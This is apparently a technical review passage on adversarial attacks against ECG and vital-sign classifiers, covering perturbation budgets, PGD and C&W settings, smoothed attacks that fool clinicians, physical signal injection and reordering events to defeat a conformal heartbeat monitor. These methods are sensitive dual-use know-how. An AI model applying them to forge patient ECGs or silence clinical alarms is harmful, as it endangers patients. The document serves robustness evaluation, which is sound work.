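Most of the ECG settings in the table below come from 2019–2024 studies of networks that are now old. Han and colleagues used a budget of 10 on CinC 2017. Shao and colleagues kept Han's step size but varied the budget in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*. In *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, Ma and Liang ran 100-step PGD on CPSC2018 at eight budgets, which Chen and colleagues reused in their 2024 tests of the CASLCNet network. In *ECG-ATK-GAN*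 (2021), Hossain, Kamran and colleagues attacked single heartbeats from MIT-BIH. They tried budgets from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose the ones that gave realistic-looking traces.

The tabular benchmark of He and colleagues (2025) covers eleven datasets, one of them medical. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) computed a universal perturbation, a single change that an attacker adds to every patient's ECG. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) is about images, but it reports its settings more fully than the ECG studies do.

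The microvolt column uses the example window of −0.5 to 1.5 millivolts from the discussion of scaling. For scaled data, the microvolt values would differ in another patient.

| Study | Data and scale | Attack | ε | ε in microvolts | Steps × step size | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | CinC 2017, stored units | PGD | 10 | 10 | 20 × 1 | clean start |
| Han and colleagues | CinC 2017, stored units | SAP | 10 | 10 | 40 × 1 | starts from the PGD result |
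| Shao and colleagues | CinC 2017, stored units | PGD | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 | 20 × 1 | clean start |
| Ma and Liang | CPSC2018, −1 to 1 | PGD | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.5 to 150 | 100 × not given | |
| Chen and colleagues | CPSC2018, −1 to 1 | PGD | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.5 to 150 | 100 × not given | random start |
| Chen and colleagues | MIT-BIH, 0 to 1 | PGD | 0.01 to 0.3 | 20 to 600 | 100 × not given | random start |
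| Chen and colleagues | MIT-BIH, 0 to 1 | MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 200 | 100 × 0.01 | |
| Chen and colleagues | both | C&W | not given | | 100 steps | c and κ not given |
| Hossain and colleagues | MIT-BIH, 0 to 1 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.01 | 20 | not given | |
| Hossain and colleagues | MIT-BIH, 0 to 1 | C&W, ℓ∞ version | 0.1 | 200 | not given | |
| Jia and Liao | PTB-XL, millivolts | universal, smoothed | 0.1 or 0.2, by lead | 100 or 200 | not given | frequencies below 15 Hz |
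| He and colleagues | tabular, 0 to 1 | BIM, PGD | 0.01 to 1 | | 10 × ε/10 | random start for PGD |
| He and colleagues | tabular, 0 to 1 | C&W, ℓ2 version | none | | 10 values of c × 10 steps | learning rate 0.1, first c 0.001, κ = 0 |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | images | PGD against classifier and detector | 8/255 | | 50 × 0.002 | random start, five runs |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | images | C&W | 8/255 | | 50 steps | |

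All budgets in the table are ℓ∞ limits. None of these studies attacks an ECG foundation model, a large network pretrained on many recordings and then adapted to particular diagnoses.

The budgets also differ between attacks within a single study. Hossain and colleagues allow C&W ten times as much change as PGD, and *A Few Large Shifts* uses ε = 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD in its main comparison. A higher success rate for the attack with the larger budget is weak evidence that its algorithm searches better.

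### Budgets in microvolts

Han and colleagues do not give a unit for their budget of 10, but it is very likely 10 microvolts. The dataset of Clifford and colleagues stores 1,000 units per millivolt, so the budget is 10 microvolts if the network reads the stored numbers directly. On standardised data, a change of 10 would be ten standard deviations and would hide the heartbeat. Jia and Liao also describe the limit as 10 microvolts. On standard ECG paper, where a millivolt is 10 millimetres high, 10 microvolts is a tenth of a millimetre.

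In SAP, the 10-microvolt limit applies to the perturbation before smoothing. Smoothing only averages neighbouring values, so the final change cannot exceed the limit either.

The stored file has a resolution of one microvolt, so an attacker saving the altered trace in the same format must round every sample to a whole number. Rounding does not change the output of Han and colleagues' plain PGD attack, because it starts from whole numbers, moves in steps of 1 and clips at 10. SAP's averages are usually not whole numbers, and an attack with a budget of 1.5 microvolts could lose much of its effect in rounding. An evaluator can check for this loss by rounding the attacked trace before passing it to the model.

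Very small budgets are enough to defeat an undefended network. Ma and Liang's ordinary 12-lead classifier was 80% accurate on clean recordings. Under their 100-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 63% at ε = 0.001, 27% at 0.003 and zero at 0.01, which correspond to 1.5, 4.5 and 15 microvolts in the example window. Testing the same network at 150 microvolts would add no information, although larger budgets can still show differences between defended networks.

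A universal perturbation needs a larger amplitude limit because it has to work on many patients' heartbeats. Jia and Liao found a limit of 0.01 millivolts too small. They tested limits from 0.02 to 0.60 millivolts for leads V2 to V6 and chose 0.2 millivolts, where the attack's success rate passed 90% and the altered traces still closely resembled the originals by a standard similarity score. For the limb leads and V1, where the signal is smaller, they used 0.1 millivolts.

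Budgets carried over from image research can be far too large or too small. A common choice is 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight grey levels. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses it for FGSM, PGD and BIM. After min-max scaling, this budget allows a change of 63 microvolts in the example ECG window. On the stored CinC 2017 values, it allows a change of only 0.03, well below the resolution of the file, so a model that reads those values would appear almost perfectly robust.

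Some newer attacks have no voltage budget. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes an attack on a model that detects weak pumping of the heart in children with congenital heart disease. An encoder network converts the ECG into a list of numbers, PGD alters the list, and a decoder converts the result back into a trace. A change of a given size in the list may alter one child's trace by 5 microvolts and another's by 50. To compare such an attack with ordinary PGD, an evaluator has to measure the difference between the original and decoded traces.

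### Budgets for vital signs and patient records

For standardised vital signs, ε is measured in standard deviations. The ε of 0.2 that silences the four-sign alarm corresponds to a heart-rate change of only 3 beats a minute, but an ε of 1 would allow simultaneous changes of 15 beats a minute, 5 breaths a minute, 2.5 percentage points of SpO2 and 0.6 °C.

Under min-max scaling, a small ε can allow large clinical changes to a patient record, because the scale depends on the most extreme patients in the dataset. If ages run from 18 to 90, ε = 0.1 allows a change of about seven years. If creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, runs from 0.3 to 15 mg/dL, the same ε allows a change of about 1.5 mg/dL. That would take a patient from a normal 0.9 to 2.4, which suggests serious kidney disease. A single outlier in the training data can double the clinical change that the same ε allows.

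### When a budget can change the diagnosis

An adversarial example must have the same correct label as the original input. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a healthy ECG trace into one that a cardiologist would call diseased, a changed prediction may be correct.

The ST segment gives a useful scale for judging a perturbation budget ε. It is the stretch of the trace between the tall spike of a heartbeat and the broad wave that follows, and a raised ST segment can be a sign of a heart attack. In most leads, the usual criterion is an elevation of 0.1 millivolts (100 microvolts) above the baseline. The elevation is the difference between two parts of the trace, so an attacker can change it by up to 2ε by raising one part by ε and lowering the other by ε. A budget of 50 microvolts is therefore enough to create a 100-microvolt elevation in a patient who has none, or to remove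 one completely. Even a budget of 10 microvolts can move a patient across the threshold if the true elevation is between 80 and 120 microvolts.

In the example window, 50 microvolts correspond to ε = 0.025 after min-max scaling and 0.033 after division by the maximum. The largest budget on CPSC2018, 0.1, is 150 microvolts. ST elevation and ST depression are two of the nine classes in that dataset, and each accounts for 50 of the 450 recordings in Ma and Liang's test set. A model whose prediction stayed the same under every change of up to 150 microvolts would have to ignore ST shifts of up to 300 microvolts, and so would detect both conditions poorly. High robust accuracy at this budget is therefore not clearly a good result. Ma and Liang concentrate on budgets up to 0.01 because they consider larger noise obvious to the eye.

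A perturbation's visibility is a poor guide to whether it changes the diagnosis. A jagged perturbation may be obvious but leave the rhythm easy to read, while a smooth rise in the ST segment can look natural and change the diagnosis. Jia and Liao's universal perturbation did roughly the latter. The added signal resembled an ST elevation, and although the attack was untargeted, 90.2% of the successful attacks made the model report a heart attack. The cardiologists they consulted found changes of this size consistent with real disease.

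Jia and Liao treat these traces as adversarial examples that could deceive both the model and the doctor. But if a cardiologist would also read the altered trace as a heart attack, its correct label has changed and the model's classification is not an error. The attacker has forged a medical record, which is a serious security problem. Making the classifier more robust would not necessarily solve it, because the classifier should respond to a real ST elevation of the same shape.

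Rhythm diagnoses tolerate larger perturbations. Atrial fibrillation is diagnosed largely from the spacing of the beats, which a 10-microvolt change cannot alter. When clinicians compared pairs of traces for Han and colleagues, they almost always put the original and the altered trace in the same class. This supports the 10-microvolt budget for the four CinC 2017 classes, but not the 600 microvolts that Chen and colleagues allow on MIT-BIH at ε = 0.3. A 600-microvolt change could erase a P wave, the small wave before each normal beat that helps to distinguish a supraventricular beat from a normal one.

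The budget also sets a mathematical limit on any classifier's robust accuracy. If two recordings with different labels differ by no more than 2ε at every sample, a third trace lies within ε of both. The classifier gives that trace one label, so an attacker can use it to cause an error on at least one of the two recordings. With data scaled from 0 to 1, this applies to every such pair once ε reaches 0.5, because an attacker can then set every value to 0.5. A perfect attack would therefore leave any classifier with a robust accuracy no higher than the share of the largest class. He and colleagues test budgets of 0.5 and 1. If a model exceeds the limit at either budget, the attack has failed to find changes that must exist.

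Evaluators can estimate this limit for their own data. For each test input, they find the closest training input with a different label, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and halve the distance. Once ε reaches that value, no classifier can be robust on both inputs.

Setting the budget is harder for models that predict a later event. Changing a patient's recorded heart rate does not change whether the patient died in hospital, so the label in the dataset stays the same however large the change. A sensible model should nevertheless predict a lower risk if every reading moves into the normal range. For mortality or sepsis models, the budget is therefore too large if a clinician who saw the altered readings would be right to change the forecast.

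### Steps, step size and reach

An attack cannot use its full perturbation budget ε if its steps are too small or too few to reach the edge. In ℓ∞ PGD, each step moves a value by at most α, so T steps move it by at most Tα. An attack that starts from the clean input needs Tα to be at least ε, while one with a random start may begin at the opposite edge and need 2ε. The ratio Tα/ε is therefore useful to compute for any published attack. A ratio below 1 puts part of the budget out of reach from a clean start, and a ratio of 2 or more lets every value cross the whole permitted range.

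An attack's reach is its number of steps multiplied by its step size. The PGD attack of Han and colleagues takes 20 steps of one tenth of the perturbation budget, so its reach is 2 times the budget. The reach is 10 times the budget in the MI-FGSM attack of Chen and colleagues. *A Few Large Shifts* uses 50 steps of 0.002, which give a reach of 0.1, or 3.2 times its budget of 8/255.

Shao and colleagues kept 20 steps of size 1 while they raised ε from 5 to 25. Accuracy fell at first and then stayed level as ε grew. Twenty steps can change a value by at most 20, so the attack at ε = 25 is the same as at ε = 20. At ε = 15, a value reaches the edge of the budget only if the steps towards it outnumber the steps away from it by 15. At least the last part of the plateau therefore results from the fixed number and size of steps, and is not evidence that the networks can withstand larger changes.

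The PGD formula that Shao and colleagues print is also wrong, because it limits each new point's distance from the previous point instead of from the original trace. With steps of size 1, that limit would never take effect at any of their five budgets, so all five would give identical results. Accuracy changed with ε, so their code probably clips correctly and only the printed formula is wrong.

He et al. take ten steps of ε/10, so the ratio is exactly 1. This is just enough for BIM, which starts at the clean input, if every step moves a value in the same direction, but it is too little for PGD with a random start. In a linear model, for example, each value should move to one particular edge of the budget. Half of the values start on the correct side of the original and reach that edge. The other half start on the wrong side and end, on average, halfway between the original and the edge.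 Across all values, the attack therefore covers an average of 75% of the distance that FGSM covers in a single step.

In the alarm example with ε = 0.20, FGSM lowers the logit by 0.52 and silences the alarm. Ten PGD steps of 0.02 from a random start lower it by 0.39 on average, and the alarm usually still sounds. Restarts help here because, with only four inputs, about one start in 16 puts every value on the side the attack pushes towards. With the 9,000 samples of an ECG recording, almost no start does, and every run achieves close to 75% of FGSM's reduction. Logistic regression, one of the four models in He and colleagues' benchmark, is linear in the same way, so their PGD should look weaker on it than FGSM at the same ε, before accounting for any limits on the data. Chen and colleagues use the same ten steps of ε/10 to generate the attacked heartbeats for adversarial training.

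Larger steps avoid this problem. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* describes a step size of ε/4 as standard practice, which lets a value cross the whole range in eight steps. But a large step can jump over the point where the loss is highest. An attack can compensate by saving the input with the highest loss so far, or by using shorter steps towards the end.

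### Convergence curves

An evaluator can see whether an attack has had enough steps by plotting robust accuracy against the number of steps, with ε and the step size α fixed. Suppose 100 deteriorating patients have alarm logits spread evenly between 0 and 1.04. The attack starts from the clean readings, with ε = 0.20 and α = 0.01. Each step lowers every logit by 0.026 until the readings reach the edge of the budget. Robust accuracy is about 87% after 5 steps, 75% after 10 and 50% after 20, and it is still 50% after 40. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps would have overstated robust accuracy by 25 percentage points.

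If the curve is still falling at the number of steps a study used, the reported accuracy is too high. The step size must stay fixed along the curve. With α = ε/T, as in He and colleagues' benchmark, a value can move by at most ε in total, however many steps are used, so the curve can level off while many values have still moved by less than ε.

A plot of accuracy against ε, such as the one by Shao and colleagues, shows how accuracy changes with perturbation size. It cannot replace a convergence curve, which shows whether the attack ran for enough steps. The two plots are more useful together because, when accuracy stops falling as ε grows, running the attack again with more steps shows whether it was too short.

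A flat convergence curve shows only that more steps of the same kind would not help. An attack with new random starts or a different loss may still find errors. None of the ECG studies in the table reports how many restarts it used. Hossain and colleagues describe PGD as an attack with random restarts but do not give a number.

### How long C&W has to search

C&W can fail differently, because it has to find a suitable c as well as a suitable change. In the alarm example, c has to be above about 0.51. He and colleagues start at 0.001 and try ten values. If the software multiplies c by ten after each failure, it tries 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and then 1, which succeeds and leaves six attempts to refine c. If it doubles c instead, the tenth and last value is 0.512, which is barely enough.

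Ten optimisation steps may not be enough to take advantage of it. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 goes about 89% of the way to the best change in ten steps. At c = 0.512, this leaves the logit at 0.05 instead of just below zero, so the alarm still sounds. The evaluator would record a failed attack and count the patient's reading as robust, although a change of length 0.364 silences the alarm.

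C&W has no perturbation budget in its ℓ2 form, so its failures need more explanation than PGD's. He and colleagues found lower success rates for C&W than for the ℓ∞ attacks on two of their three datasets with both numerical and categorical columns. They ran C&W for only 100 optimisation steps in total, which could account for part of that gap. Rerunning C&W on a sample of the same rows with 1,000 steps for each value of c would show how much.

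The learning rate matters too, and its effect depends on the scale of the data. A rate suitable for pixels between 0 and 1 would be tiny for stored ECG values in the hundreds.

Software libraries have default values for these settings, and many papers do not report the values used. Hossain and colleagues generated their attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, and report ε but no step counts. *A Few Large Shifts* gives 50 steps for C&W but describes the search over c only as "default or conventional". Defaults differ between libraries and can change between versions, so a reader who wants to repeat such an attack needs either the library's name and version number or the complete list of values.

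### Computing cost

Nearly all the computation in these attacks goes into gradients, so the number of gradients computed per input is a fair measure of search effort.

| Attack and settings | Gradients per input |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| PGD, He and colleagues | 10 |
| PGD, Han and colleagues | 20 |
| SAP including its PGD start, Han and colleagues | 60 |
| PGD, Ma and Liang | 100 |
| C&W, He and colleagues | 100 |
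| PGD with five runs, *A Few Large Shifts* | 250 |

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on handwritten digits with 100 steps per run, which takes 2,000 gradient steps per input. A C&W attack that tries ten values of c, with 1,000 steps for each, takes 10,000.

FGSM is still in use partly because it takes little compute. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test of a clinical model, although the paper describes PGD as substantially stronger. The study also trained its hardened models on FGSM examples, so the test repeats the attack used in training.

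Saving computing time is a much better reason for using a short attack in training than in testing, because adversarial training attacks every example again in each epoch, or pass through the training data. Ma and Liang therefore used 20 steps in training and 100 in testing, Chen and colleagues used 10 and 100, and Shao and colleagues used 5 and 20. Ma and Liang trained their ordinary network for 70 epochs in under two hours, or less than 103 seconds an epoch. With adversarial training, an epoch took about 600 seconds. They added attacked recordings only from the eleventh epoch, so the 60 adversarial epochs took about ten hours.

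An evaluator attacks the test set only once for each setting. Chen and colleagues' test set has 21,892 heartbeats, so an attack with 100 steps at each of six budgets needs about 13 million gradients, but a graphics processor computes many at once. In batches of 512, the size Chen and colleagues used in training, the attack takes 25,800 passes through a small network. Longer recordings take more computation. Each of Ma and Liang's 12-lead inputs contains about 270,000 numbers, compared with 280 for a heartbeat in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

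The evaluator can reduce computation further by dropping each recording once an attack has found an error on it, and using the remaining steps and restarts on the recordings that the model still classifies correctly. If a model has a robust accuracy of 40% after the first run, each later run needs at most 40% as many gradients.

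## Making an attacked waveform look physiological

A perturbation budget limits how far each ECG sample can move, but not the shape the changes form together. FGSM and PGD tend to produce shapes that a heart does not. Both use only the sign of the gradient, so at each step every sample moves up or down by the same amount. An FGSM perturbation therefore has two heights, +ε and −ε. PGD can leave samples in between, but after enough steps many sit at +ε or −ε. The perturbation is flat where neighbouring samples share a sign and jumps by up to 2ε where the sign changes. Han and colleagues found these square waves in their PGD examples and judged them physiologically implausible.

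An attack with a budget of 10 microvolts can lower one sample by 10 microvolts and raise the next by 10, adding a 20-microvolt jump within 1/300 of a second. Nobody would notice it on the steep side of an R-peak, where the voltage may change by 80 microvolts between samples. Between beats, the trace is nearly flat, so the same jump shows up as a small step.

A cardiologist may notice a perturbation even when ε is small. Raising every sample by 10 microvolts has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as alternately raising and lowering samples by 10 microvolts. The first change shifts the whole trace slightly without changing its shape, while the second makes the trace look fuzzy. Small changes are also easier to see in curves than in images. In *ECGadv*, Chen and colleagues plotted two arrays of numbers that differed by small perturbations, both as grey-scale images and as line curves, and the difference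 was much clearer in the curves.

### Smooth adversarial perturbations

Han and colleagues' remedy is the smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). It runs PGD on a hidden variable θ, which has one number for each ECG sample, and adds only a smoothed version of θ to the trace:

1. Run ordinary PGD on the ECG and take the resulting perturbation as the first θ.
2. Convolve θ with five Gaussian kernels. Each convolution replaces every value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, in which nearer neighbours count for more. The kernels span 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples, with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 samples.
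3. Average the five smoothed versions and add the result to the clean ECG.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, move each value of θ by one step in the direction of the sign, and clip θ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In symbols, with ∗ for convolution and K₁ to K₅ for the kernels:

x′ = x + (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + θ∗K₃ + θ∗K₄ + θ∗K₅) / 5

Averaging five convolutions is the same as convolving once with the average kernel, which is 19 samples wide and gives the central sample a weight of about 0.17. A jump in θ from −10 to +10 microvolts becomes a slope that lasts 63 milliseconds and never rises by more than 3.3 microvolts from one sample to the next. If θ alternates between +10 and −10 microvolts, the smoothing reduces it to about 0.4 microvolts.

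SAP smooths the perturbation during the search, not after it, because a finished PGD perturbation may owe its effect to jagged detail that smoothing would remove. The gradient passes back through the convolution, so it measures the effect of the smoothed perturbation, and the attack searches only for perturbations that still work after smoothing. θ can still be a square wave, because the network receives only the smoothed version.

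Jia and Liao compared their universal perturbation, which they smoothed during optimisation, with one that they filtered after computing it. On the network used to compute the perturbations, the success rates were close, at 82.5% for smoothing during optimisation and 80.3% for filtering afterwards. When they transferred the perturbations to a ResNet, a different type of network, the rates were 58.1% and 16.6%, but filtering afterwards did slightly better on a third network. The two attacks also used different algorithms, so the timing of the filter may not explain the whole gap on the ResNet.

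Ordinary ECG filters do little against SAP. At 300 samples a second, SAP's average kernel keeps about 94% of a 5 Hz wave, 59% of a 15 Hz wave and 11% of a 50 Hz wave. Most of the perturbation therefore lies at frequencies that an ECG filter has to let through. *CPR* (2025) describes SAP waveforms as biologically plausible and resistant to frequency filtering.

The kernels have a fixed length in samples, so the amount of smoothing depends on the recording's sampling rate. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* reuses all five at 250 samples a second, where the widest lasts 76 milliseconds; at 500 samples a second it would last 38 milliseconds. An evaluator who applies SAP to another dataset should rescale the kernels or at least report their length in milliseconds.

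That study also tries a more ambitious way of producing plausible traces, by attacking an encoder's compressed version of the ECG. The idea is that a decoder trained on real ECGs will mostly produce realistic waveforms however the attack changes the compressed version. A further term is meant to keep the altered trace similar to the original. As printed, however, the formula subtracts the similarity from a quantity that the attack maximises, so it rewards a less similar trace. The code may well use the opposite sign.

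### What the clinicians saw

The 13-layer network was 88% accurate on the tenth of CinC 2017 that Han and colleagues had kept for testing. SAP fooled it on 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. Two clinicians, one board-certified in medicine and the other in cardiac electrophysiology, read the traces for two tasks.

In the first task, the clinicians compared original and SAP traces and judged 246.5 of 250 pairs, on average, to be of the same class. In the second task, they tried to pick out the attacked trace in each pair. They were right for 95% of 100 PGD pairs and 62% of 100 SAP pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If they recognised some attacked traces and guessed the rest, they recognised about 90% of the PGD traces and 24% of the SAP traces.

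Smoothing hid most of the visible evidence, but the paper's word for its examples, "indistinguishable", is a little too strong. The electrophysiologist picked correctly in 65% of the SAP pairs and the other clinician in 59%. Someone guessing would get 65 or more out of 100 right less than once in 500 attempts. However, unlike a doctor in a clinic, both clinicians had the original beside the attacked trace and knew that one of the two was false.

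The side-by-side layout also affects the first task, but in the opposite direction, because a reader who sees two nearly identical curves is likely to say that they belong to the same class. Asking readers to diagnose each trace separately, without the original in view, would be a stricter test of whether the attacked trace still belonged to its original class.

Han and colleagues also checked whether SAP finds rare, isolated points. They took one adversarial trace, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 stored units (very likely microvolts), smoothed the perturbation again and clipped it. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every variant. Adding noise still gave adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. The variants differed little from one another, though, because the smoothing kernels reduce the noise to about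 1.5 units. Joining the left half of one variant to the right half of another, at a point where the curves crossed, also produced adversarial examples.

These results come from two readers and one network. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, and the network it tested is older. The reader results may not hold for other clinicians or for 12-lead ECGs, where a reader can compare leads. Newer networks can also be vulnerable to PGD. In December 2025, Jia and Liao reported a robustness of only 4.1% against it for their undefended model.

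### Smoothness as a distance

SAP builds smoothness into the way it constructs the change. *ECGadv* makes it part of what the attack minimises. Its attack has the structure of C&W, with a target class t and a free choice of distance d:

minimise d(δ) + c · max( max_{j≠t} Z_j − Z_t , 0 )

Chen and colleagues define d as the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation, δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂ and so on. A perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 microvolts has differences of 20 and −20, so d is 400. For a 1 Hz wave of the same height, sampled 300 times a second, d is about 0.02. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm, but d is roughly 18,000 times larger for the first.

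The measure is zero for a steadily rising line, because the differences between successive samples are equal and so have a variance of zero, although Chen and colleagues write that a value of zero means a constant shift. The attack can therefore add a steady drift of any height without increasing the measure. One of their three versions also penalises height by adding the squared ℓ2 norm with a weight of 0.01.

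They had first considered dynamic time warping, which compares two curves while allowing local stretching in time. A version with usable gradients took about 12 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.05 seconds for the variance.

The attacks succeeded almost every time with all three distances, but the altered traces looked different. With the ℓ2 norm, they had small peaks in quick succession, which a heart would hardly ever produce. Chen and colleagues asked 57 people without medical training which of two altered traces was closer to the original. They chose the smooth version over the ℓ2 version in 81% of comparisons, and over the combined version in only 60%.

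Three cardiologists then diagnosed 48 shuffled traces, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. Han and colleagues did not run this stricter test. All three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including the spiky ℓ2 versions. They relied on the intervals between peaks and attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise. An attack can therefore be visible without changing the diagnosis. However, the sample was small and contained only normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and other rhythms, where the spacing of the beats matters most. We can't infer from it what would happen to a diagnosis that depends on the height of the ST segment.

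*ECGadv* distinguishes two types of attacker. A Type I attacker can edit the recording, like a cardiologist who wants to deceive an insurer's checking software or a hacker who intercepts an upload. Chen and colleagues explain that such an attacker might not substitute another patient's ECG because the traces are distinctive enough to identify people, so a comparison with the patient's earlier recordings could expose the swap. A Type II attacker cannot edit the file and must interfere with the signal while the device measures it.

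### Attacks confined to frequency bands

An evaluator can also restrict the perturbation to chosen frequencies. The attack takes the perturbation's Fourier transform, which expresses it as a sum of waves, sets the unwanted frequencies to zero and transforms it back. Unlike SAP's smoothing, this can exceed the amplitude limit, because a sharp frequency cut makes the perturbation overshoot near jumps. For example, a square wave of ±10 microvolts can reach nearly ±12 after filtering. Shrinking the whole perturbation is better than clipping the excess, because clipping puts high frequencies back in.

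Tiwari's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, compared attacks limited to certain frequency bands with FGSM and PGD on MIT-BIH heartbeats and CHB-MIT seizure EEGs. On both datasets, perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz reduced performance most steeply. That band is a thirtieth of the frequency range of a recording sampled at 300 Hz, so the attack has far fewer ways to vary the trace than unrestricted PGD. Protecting the range from 5 to 20 Hz, which contains much of the main spike of the heartbeat, made the ECG models significantly more robust. The EEG models remained sensitive to slow changes even under strict limits, and rare classes were affected more than common ones.

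These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency noise that a filter can remove. They also make it less safe to assume that a perturbed ECG keeps its original label. The ST segment and the T wave after it change slowly, so a perturbation below 5 Hz acts on features that cardiologists use. The risk of changing the correct label is smaller for heartbeat classes than for heart attacks, but evaluators who confine an attack to low frequencies have more reason to ask clinicians to read the perturbed ECGs.

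### Physical signals

Han and colleagues thought their attack would be difficult to repeat on a real device, according to *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020), a news report on their work.

The simulated Type II attack in *ECGadv* accounts for device filters as well as unknown timing. Devices filter out slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains interference at 50 or 60 Hz, so the optimisation removes those frequencies from the perturbation in advance. Each perturbation is made from one recording but has to work on others of the same class. A larger change works across more time shifts and more patients, so the method sets a minimum size as well as a maximum. The high success rate of these attacks therefore does not show that invisible changes would work. Success also usually fell sharply when Chen and colleagues shortened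 the perturbation from 30 seconds towards 5, except where the target was the broad "other rhythm" class.

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built the attack hardware. They attacked a classifier of single heartbeats whose input first goes through a 0.5 to 50 Hz filter and an algorithm that finds each beat. If the injected wave is too tall, this algorithm counts it as an extra heartbeat, so the attack has to limit the wave's height. Attacks on long recordings don't have this constraint. The team computed "adversarial beats" that are shorter than a heartbeat and meant to work on any beat, at any position within it.

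One version of the attack imitated supraventricular beats, and its perturbation peaked at 0.19 on beats scaled from 0 to 1. The other imitated ventricular beats and peaked at 0.40. In the example window of −0.5 to 1.5 millivolts, these peaks are 375 and 800 microvolts, dozens of times the budget of Han and colleagues. In software, the first version succeeded on 65% of beats and the second on 56%.

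For the physical test, Ono and colleagues attached an electrode to a healthy volunteer and wired their device between the amplifier and the recorder. The device measured the spacing and height of the beats for five seconds, then scaled the adversarial beat to match and added it to the signal in the same rhythm. It made 40 injections in each two-minute trial. Averaged over ten trials, these caused the classifier to report about five additional supraventricular beats or three additional ventricular ones, success rates of roughly 13% and 8%. Without any attack, the classifier already reported nearly 12 supraventricular beats per trial, although the volunteer had no heart disorder.

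Ono and colleagues suspect hardware noise and imprecise scaling. An injected wave that lands on a tall peak also raises the beat's maximum, which changes every value when the software rescales the beat to between 0 and 1. Although the attacker in this experiment had the classifier's gradients and a wire into the device, the altered traces were still conspicuous enough to make an ECG specialist suspicious.

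### Larger changes that imitate disease

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao want a perturbation to get past the cardiologist, whom they call a "human firewall", by looking like disease rather than by being invisible. They argue that a limit of around 10 microvolts makes universal perturbations clinically irrelevant, partly because a cardiologist will dismiss such a small change as jitter.

The point about jitter applies to plain PGD, the attack used to illustrate it, but not to SAP, which stayed within 10 microvolts and which two clinicians mostly failed to pick out. A related objection is sound, though. If a cardiologist reads every trace, an invisible attack doesn't change the evidence they see, and they can overrule the model. Microvolt attacks matter most where software acts alone, as in a wearable monitor or an insurer's automatic check.

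The altered traces in *SCAR* are adversarial examples only if their original labels still apply, but the amplitude limits allow changes large enough to make those labels wrong. Cardiologists usually look for ST elevation of at least 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads, though in V2 and V3 the threshold is 0.15 for women and 0.2 for men of 40 or over. *SCAR* may raise leads V2 to V6 by 0.2 millivolts, so this increase alone can meet the criterion for these patients.

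However, a universal perturbation cannot do this equally well in every patient, because heart rates differ. A bump that coincides with the ST segment in one trace will fall on the flat stretch between beats in another. An elevation that appears in some beats but not others looks more like a loose electrode than a heart attack, so the original label probably still applies to those recordings.

The perturbation changed 82.5% of predictions on the original network, and 90.2% of successful attacks ended in a diagnosis of heart attack. The rate of true adversarial examples is therefore about 82% if cardiologists would agree with none of those heart attack diagnoses, and about 8% if they would agree with all of them. A blind reading could settle the question. Cardiologists would separately diagnose each trace in a mix of altered traces, originals and real heart attacks, and only the altered traces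 they still gave the original label would count.

The same doubt affects the defence results in *SCAR*. A model trained on both PGD and *SCAR* examples had a robustness of 90.2% against *SCAR* but an accuracy of 71.2% on clean recordings. A model is unlikely to be right more often under attack than without it, so the 90.2% is probably the share of predictions that the attack did not change. When the altered trace shows a heart attack, an unchanged prediction of "normal" is a missed diagnosis.

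### Reordering authentic events

*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) attacks a heartbeat monitor without changing the waveform. As a safeguard, the monitor adds conformal prediction to a classifier, so that it returns a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. It includes a class if 1 minus the class's probability is no greater than a threshold. If the classifier calls a ventricular beat normal, the ventricular class can therefore still appear in the set, where a clinician may notice it.

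When a physician's verified diagnosis arrives, after some delay, the monitor adjusts the threshold for that class, raising it by 0.072 if the set had missed the beat and lowering it by 0.008 if the set had included it. Between updates, the threshold drifts back towards its starting value of 0.92. Its value therefore depends on the order in which earlier events arrived. The attacker moves real transmissions earlier or later, each by at most d positions, so that the threshold is low when a particular ventricular beat comes up.

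In one successful attack on an MIT-BIH recording, the classifier gave the ventricular class a probability of about 9%, so its score was 0.906. In the normal order, the threshold was 0.959 and the class stayed in the set. Reordering left every voltage, label and probability unchanged but lowered the threshold to 0.880, so the class dropped out.

Vashagh and Vashagh tested their attack against two classifiers on recordings they had not used to design it. The attack suppressed four of six eligible beats for one classifier and six of ten for the other, while random reorderings within the same limits suppressed 4% and 12%. The samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for the first result runs from 30% to 90%. On a second dataset, the attack suppressed five of 15 beats for each classifier. The attack requires complete knowledge of the monitor and works only on beats that the classifier has already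 missed.

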